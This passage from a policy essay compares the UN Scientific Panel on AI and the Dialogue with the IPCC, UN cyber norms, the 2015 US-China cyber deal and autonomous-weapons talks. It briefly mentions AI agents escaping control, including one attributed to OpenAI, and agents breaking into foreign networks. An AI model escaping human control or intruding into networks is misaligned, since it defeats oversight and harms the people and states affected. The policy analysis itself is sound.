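They want the panel to publish its methods and records of its deliberations. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, pooled funding, and a firewall between the scientists and the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the panel's secretariat. Dignum sat on the UN Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

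Other reports have added to the concern about the panel's ties to industry. Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

The panel does not seem to have answered Tucker and colleagues directly. The UN's general position is that members must disclose their interests and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. Its September press release repeated the second point. The lack of UN review partly answers the worry about political editing, but the disclosures are private, so they do little to reassure the public about members' ties to companies.

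I think the missing disagreements matter most for the U.S.–China question. If the American and Chinese members all thought that current training methods could produce uncontrollable agents, both governments would have reason to pay attention. If they disagreed, officials would know which question needed more research. Officials can't learn either of these things from a general consensus statement.

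### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Another international group is also doing this work. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025, according to the British government's page on the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

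| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly | Over 100 experts, led by Bengio | Hundreds of scientists |
| Backing from states | 117 voted to appoint the members | 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser | Nearly every government has been a member |
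| Subject | Opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | Abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate science, effects and responses |
| Do governments approve the text? | No | No | Yes, the summaries, line by line |
| Pace | Yearly, plus briefs | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | Every six to seven years |

The UN panel's report and the International AI Safety Report overlap a great deal on safety, but their agreement is not independent confirmation. Yoshua Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel cites the Safety Report for some of its central points. One is the "evidence dilemma": governments may act too early on weak evidence or wait until it is too late.

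The panel covers a broader range of subjects, including farming, schools and neglected languages, which many developing countries care about more than runaway agents. It also has a much wider political base, with members from all five of the UN's regional groups. A government that ignored a report from a British summit may find it harder to dismiss one whose authors it voted to appoint. But the United States, where the panel most needs this advantage, voted against appointing them, so the advantage is weakest there.

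### What the climate panel gained from government approval

Supporters often hope that the Scientific Panel will do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) did for climate change. The IPCC's first assessment came out in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Its second preceded the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and its fifth preceded the Paris Agreement of 2015. Other pressures contributed to all three agreements, but the reports gave negotiators common figures, so they could spend less time arguing about whether the planet was warming and more time arguing about who should cut emissions.

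Government approval helped because officials go through each summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists, and a government that has accepted a sentence can't easily call it false at the next negotiation. But governments can also remove what they dislike. In 2014, they cut one summary's figures showing emissions by country income group, although the material stayed in the underlying report. Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

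Accepting the science also did not settle the argument about interests. In 1997, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries such as China. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

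Line-by-line approval by governments would probably work badly for AI. China could object to the preliminary report's passages on mass surveillance, and the United States could object to those on how much computing power it controls. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 states could review each report and add footnotes. The footnotes would show which findings Washington or Beijing disputed, but neither government could delete those findings.

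AI also moves too fast for the IPCC's timetable. According to a study cited in the preliminary report, the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend lasted, the tasks would become more than 1,000 times longer during a six-year assessment, even at the slower rate, and three to eight times longer between yearly reports. The preliminary report gives 45 percent as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74.2 percent for a new model, though the model could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

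Thematic briefs are the panel's best answer to this. The panel published its brief on agents about two months after the events, in time for the Security Council's meeting on frontier AI. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than full reports, and it released this one as an unedited draft. A serious mistake in a hurried brief would give governments an excuse to ignore the next one.

### Does evidence change what rivals want?

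When António Guterres launched the preliminary report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). A government that knows about a danger may still have no reason to act, depending on who would suffer from the danger and who could reduce it.

In the slowdown game, racing was worth 5 points against a rival that slowed down and 1 against a rival that raced, while slowing down was worth 3 and 0 respectively. Suppose a country that races also risks losing control of its own models, which lowers its score by *d* points on average. Racing is now worth 5 − *d* or 1 − *d*.

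- If *d* is below 1, racing is still better whatever the rival does.
- If *d* is between 1 and 2, each country wants to race if the other slows down, and to slow down if the other races, so each will wait for the other to give way.
- If *d* is above 2, slowing down is better whatever the rival does, and neither side needs a promise from the other.

Evidence could therefore change what both governments do even if both still want to stay ahead and stay in control. But *d* includes only the risk that a country's own racing adds. If Chinese leaders learned that American models were dangerous, they would have a reason to complain, but not necessarily a reason to slow their own AI development.

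The Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, is an encouraging precedent. In 1987, economists in the Reagan administration estimated that cutting these chemicals would prevent many skin cancer deaths among Americans, and that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs. The administration then pushed for the protocol, even though it generally disliked regulation. Climate science has had a weaker effect, partly because most of the benefit of one country's emissions cuts goes to other countries.

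AI could resemble either case. An agent that escapes is likely to do some of its damage at home, as OpenAI's did, which makes AI more like the ozone problem. But the panel has not estimated the size of the risk, which is scientifically sound because nobody can calculate it reliably. Without an estimate, each government can assume a value of *d* that suits its existing policy.

Events in September 2026 suggest that direct experience has influenced the United States and China more than the panel has. Mythos had alarmed both governments months earlier, and Bessent proposed the incident alert system the day before the panel's brief came out, so the brief can't have prompted the proposal. Two days after the brief, the two countries took opposite positions on global governance at the Security Council, although both had access to the same evidence.

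The panel may have more influence over the terms American and Chinese officials use. It defines loss of control over an autonomous AI system as the point at which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The U.S.–China incident channel still has no published definition of an incident, and the panel's wording would cover an agent that had escaped but not yet done any damage. Officials from both countries could adopt that wording without mentioning that it came from the UN.

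## What UN talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons show

The United States, China and Russia have discussed cyber security at the UN since 1998 and autonomous weapons since 2014. Each set of talks produced eleven principles that all three accepted, but neither has yet produced a binding rule.

### Eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace

For years, the General Assembly left cyber security to small groups of government experts, who met in private and reported only if they all agreed. Six such groups have met since 2004. Four reached agreement, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021 (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

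The 2015 group had experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) recommended eleven norms. Under these norms, a state should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, harm another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let anyone use its territory for wrongful cyber acts. It should help when another country's infrastructure is attacked and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

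Washington had good reason to accept this list. Politico called the experts' report a "breakthrough" because it contained norms that the American government had been promoting (Grigsby, 2015, *The 2015 GGE Report*). Russia, China and four Central Asian states had proposed their own code of conduct, which the experts only "noted".

The experts made all eleven norms voluntary. They also said the norms were not meant to restrict anything international law already allows, which left each government a lot of room to decide what it had agreed to.

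### From the 2017 failure to a permanent forum

The next group, of 25 experts, broke up in June 2017 without a report. Governments had already accepted that international law applies to cyberspace, but they disagreed on how. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed additions: the right to respond to another state's wrongful acts, the right to self-defence, and the laws of war. Michele Markoff, the American expert, wanted clear statements on such points and thought the draft fell short of the group's mandate. *Back to Square One?*, published by the NATO-linked cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that Russia, China and Cuba opposed such statements.

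The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) gives two explanations for the failure. One is that the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the text and only Cuba's last-minute refusal prevented a deal. The other is that the positions were too far apart from the start. The second fits later events better, because governments still haven't agreed on how international law applies to particular cyber operations.

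In 2018, the General Assembly set up two rival processes on cyber security. The United States proposed another expert group, and Russia proposed an open-ended working group that any member state could join. The United States voted against Russia's group but took part in it, and in March 2021 it joined the consensus on the group's report. This shows that the United States can vote against a UN process at the start and still accept its result. It doesn't prove that American opposition fades by itself, because the presidency had changed hands in between.

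A second working group met eleven times over four years. Its chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, had governments agree on a progress report each year, so they settled the outcome in stages. On 11 July 2025 they agreed by consensus to create a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The Trump administration did not block the agreement, but it dissociated itself from paragraphs on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, Digital Watch reported. About six weeks later it raised the same two objections to the resolution that created the Dialogue.

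The administration that rejects global governance of AI has therefore accepted a permanent UN forum on a closely related subject. A likely reason is that the Global Mechanism works by consensus, so the United States can block any decision it opposes. The United States had no such veto over the choice of the Scientific Panel's members.

The Global Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026, two weeks after the Geneva Dialogue. Egriselda López chaired both. Earlier disputes continued at the session. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association, while other governments think the existing norms are enough. Governments also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to attend. A single government could block an applicant without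 giving a reason, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reported that many delegations, mostly from developing countries, wanted the new body to start a voluntary fund that the working group had discussed but not settled.

### How well states kept the norms

States have a poor record of following the norms. In December 2015, five months after the UN published them, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some U.S. energy, water and transport networks for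 at least five years. China denies this.

Meyer cites malware hidden in an adversary's infrastructure as evidence that states often ignore the norms. But the infrastructure norm covers only activity that damages or impairs a system and breaks a state's obligations under international law. Dormant malware does no damage until someone activates it, so a government can plant it and still claim to have complied. A definition of an AI incident that required proven damage would similarly exclude threats that had not yet caused any.

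The norms may have had more effect than the known violations suggest, because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. They also give victims a common text to cite. When the European Union blamed Russia for the 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network, it appealed to standards that all UN members had accepted. This made the accusation easier to explain, but there is little sign that it made Russia more careful.

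The most practical result is a directory of officials and technical experts whom governments can contact about a cyber incident. A UN expert group recommended it in 2015, but it didn't begin operating until May 2024. It has a standard message template, and the UN tests it periodically. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network causes a cyber incident, so governments could probably use this directory for some AI warnings without waiting for a new one.

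The cyber talks have therefore reached level 2 and, with the directory, the beginnings of level 3. The norms would be reciprocal commitments (level 4) if states treated them that way, but the UN has no procedure for checking whether states follow them. ICT4Peace, a Swiss organisation that Meyer advises, wants governments to review each other's conduct, as they do at the Human Rights Council.

### The 2015 deal on commercial cyber theft

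The United States and China made a narrower promise directly to each other. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced it in Washington on 25 September 2015, two months after the UN released the eleven norms. Neither government would hack into companies to steal trade secrets or other confidential business information for the benefit of its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They also agreed to:

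- answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations promptly, and report on the results
- hold high-level talks on cybercrime twice a year and review how well each side had responded
- set up a hotline for problems with those requests
- promote norms for cyberspace and create a group of senior experts to discuss them

The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the American government had disclosed the theft of records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. American officials believed China was responsible, but the deal would not have covered such a theft because the theft was not meant to help a company.

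Washington gave up little, since it maintained that it never stole secrets for American companies. China had more to lose by refusing. The Washington Post had reported in August that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that profited from hacking, and a senior Chinese security official flew to Washington for talks shortly before Xi's visit. China could still gain by cheating, as each side can in the slowdown game, so the promise needed both a way to detect theft, which American security companies provided, and a believable threat of punishment, which the sanctions provided.

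Detected intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it linked to China, counted about 60 intrusions in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure such as the charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Some hackers may simply have become harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions against seven American companies in the three weeks after the deal was announced. My best guess is that the deal helped prolong a decline that pressure had already started, but these figures can't separate the effect of the deal from that of the pressure.

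The promise did not last. The first Trump administration and China reaffirmed it in October 2017, but a year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what it allowed. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing business secrets for Chinese intelligence, and China rejected the accusation. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and with American tariffs already in place, China probably had less reason to keep a promise it had made partly to avoid sanctions.

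Other governments adopted similar wording. Britain and China made a similar promise in October 2015. In November, less than two months after the Washington announcement, the G20 leaders met in Turkey and adopted almost the same sentence. Australia and Canada reached their own versions with China in 2017. This is a useful precedent for the current U.S.–China talks on AI because it shows that a definition the two powers agree on can quickly spread to a much larger group. But the G20 did not assign anyone to check compliance, and the theft returned despite its declaration.

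### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add protocols on particular weapons. Members adopted the latest protocol in 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

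In 2019, the parties agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. The principles don't ban any weapon or specify how much control a human must have.

The General Assembly can vote, so it is easier to see there how many countries support action on autonomous weapons. In December 2023, it passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and China abstaining. By 2025, the United States was voting against such resolutions. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the Assembly's disarmament committee to ask the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to start negotiations on "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

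The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, and a group of seven countries wanted it by 2027. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to one. That is far fewer than the 163 that supported the Assembly's resolution, partly because the resolution did not say the instrument had to be binding.

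*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed on the last night. The "protocol" first became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was then dropped. At about 2 a.m., the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia would not accept this, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide only at the end whether it will be binding.

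The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the deal showed diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The more pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, since after more than ten years of talks governments still have not decided what kind of document they are writing.

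Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, distinguishes more clearly between the two countries' conduct. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The Americans still opposed a binding treaty and had suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, among others, also preferred a non-binding agreement.

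According to the same account, China supported a new protocol or was at least willing to accept one. China may have had to give up little to take that position, because in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons with a combination of extreme features, such as having no way for a human to switch them off, and few armies would want such a weapon. Even so, rivalry between Washington and Beijing was not what stopped the talks. The American delegation mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of weapons that same week, but its position on a treaty did not change.

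### Who signed the military AI declarations

A separate series of summits covers military AI in general. Each produced a non-binding text, so a government that disliked the wording could stay out without blocking everyone else.

| Summit | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
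| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The Hague text was a general call for responsible use, and the later texts described more specific steps, such as risk assessments and testing. China and then the United States may have dropped out because endorsing the later texts meant agreeing to more, although the change of president probably explains the American decision at least as well. Voluntary summits avoid the veto that weakened the CCW mandate, but they have not kept either country involved.

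### How the Dialogue compares

| | The Dialogue | Cyber talks (Global Mechanism) | Autonomous weapons talks (CCW) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | All 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | All UN members; any state can keep an outside group out | 128 parties to the treaty |
| Decision rule | Sessions adopt nothing; the 2027 consultations need agreement among governments | Consensus | Consensus |
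| Permanence | Faces a review in 2027 | Permanent, with a review every five years | The treaty is permanent; the experts' current mandate ends in 2028 |
| Subject | Non-military AI | How states behave in cyberspace | Autonomous weapons |

The Dialogue's membership and decision rule most resemble those of the cyber talks, so the 2027 consultations could realistically produce an agreed list of principles, with nobody checking whether governments follow them. If one government can hold up the text, its drafters will probably have to remove anything specific, as happened in Geneva in November.

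The Dialogue's uncertain future could help governments reach agreement, at least a little. EU Cyber Direct argues that expiring mandates forced governments to agree on cyber texts, and that a permanent body needs another source of urgency. The review in September 2027 gives the Dialogue a similar deadline. But the cyber working group also spent a lot of time arguing about what should replace it, and the Dialogue's supporters could easily do the same.

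### Private companies build frontier AI

The comparison with AI is weakest on whose behaviour has to change. In the cyber and weapons talks, governments mostly discussed what their own hackers and soldiers may do. Xi, for example, could tell state agencies to stop stealing trade secrets. Private companies build frontier AI, so an American president would need a law, a contract or the companies' cooperation to keep a promise that developers would test their models or report escapes. Beijing has more direct control over its companies, which could make the United States wary of a deal that set the same terms for both countries.

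The role of companies in AI also has advantages for the Dialogue. A company can adopt a common test or incident form while its government is still arguing about the wording, as nine companies did with safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Companies also sell their models to the public, so outsiders can examine the models much more easily than a secret cyber unit or a weapons programme. Companies can speak at the Dialogue, whereas a single government can shut them out of the cyber talks.

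Russia is a major cyber and military power, so a cyber or weapons agreement without it would leave a large gap. But it trains very little frontier AI, so an agreement on frontier models could work without it if the United States and China took part. If the UN process required consensus, Russia could still veto an agreement, as could either of them.

The other large difference is how fast AI is changing, which counts against the Dialogue. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. The UN's cyber experts took that long to get from their first agreed report to the eleven norms, and governments took another nine years to open the contact directory.
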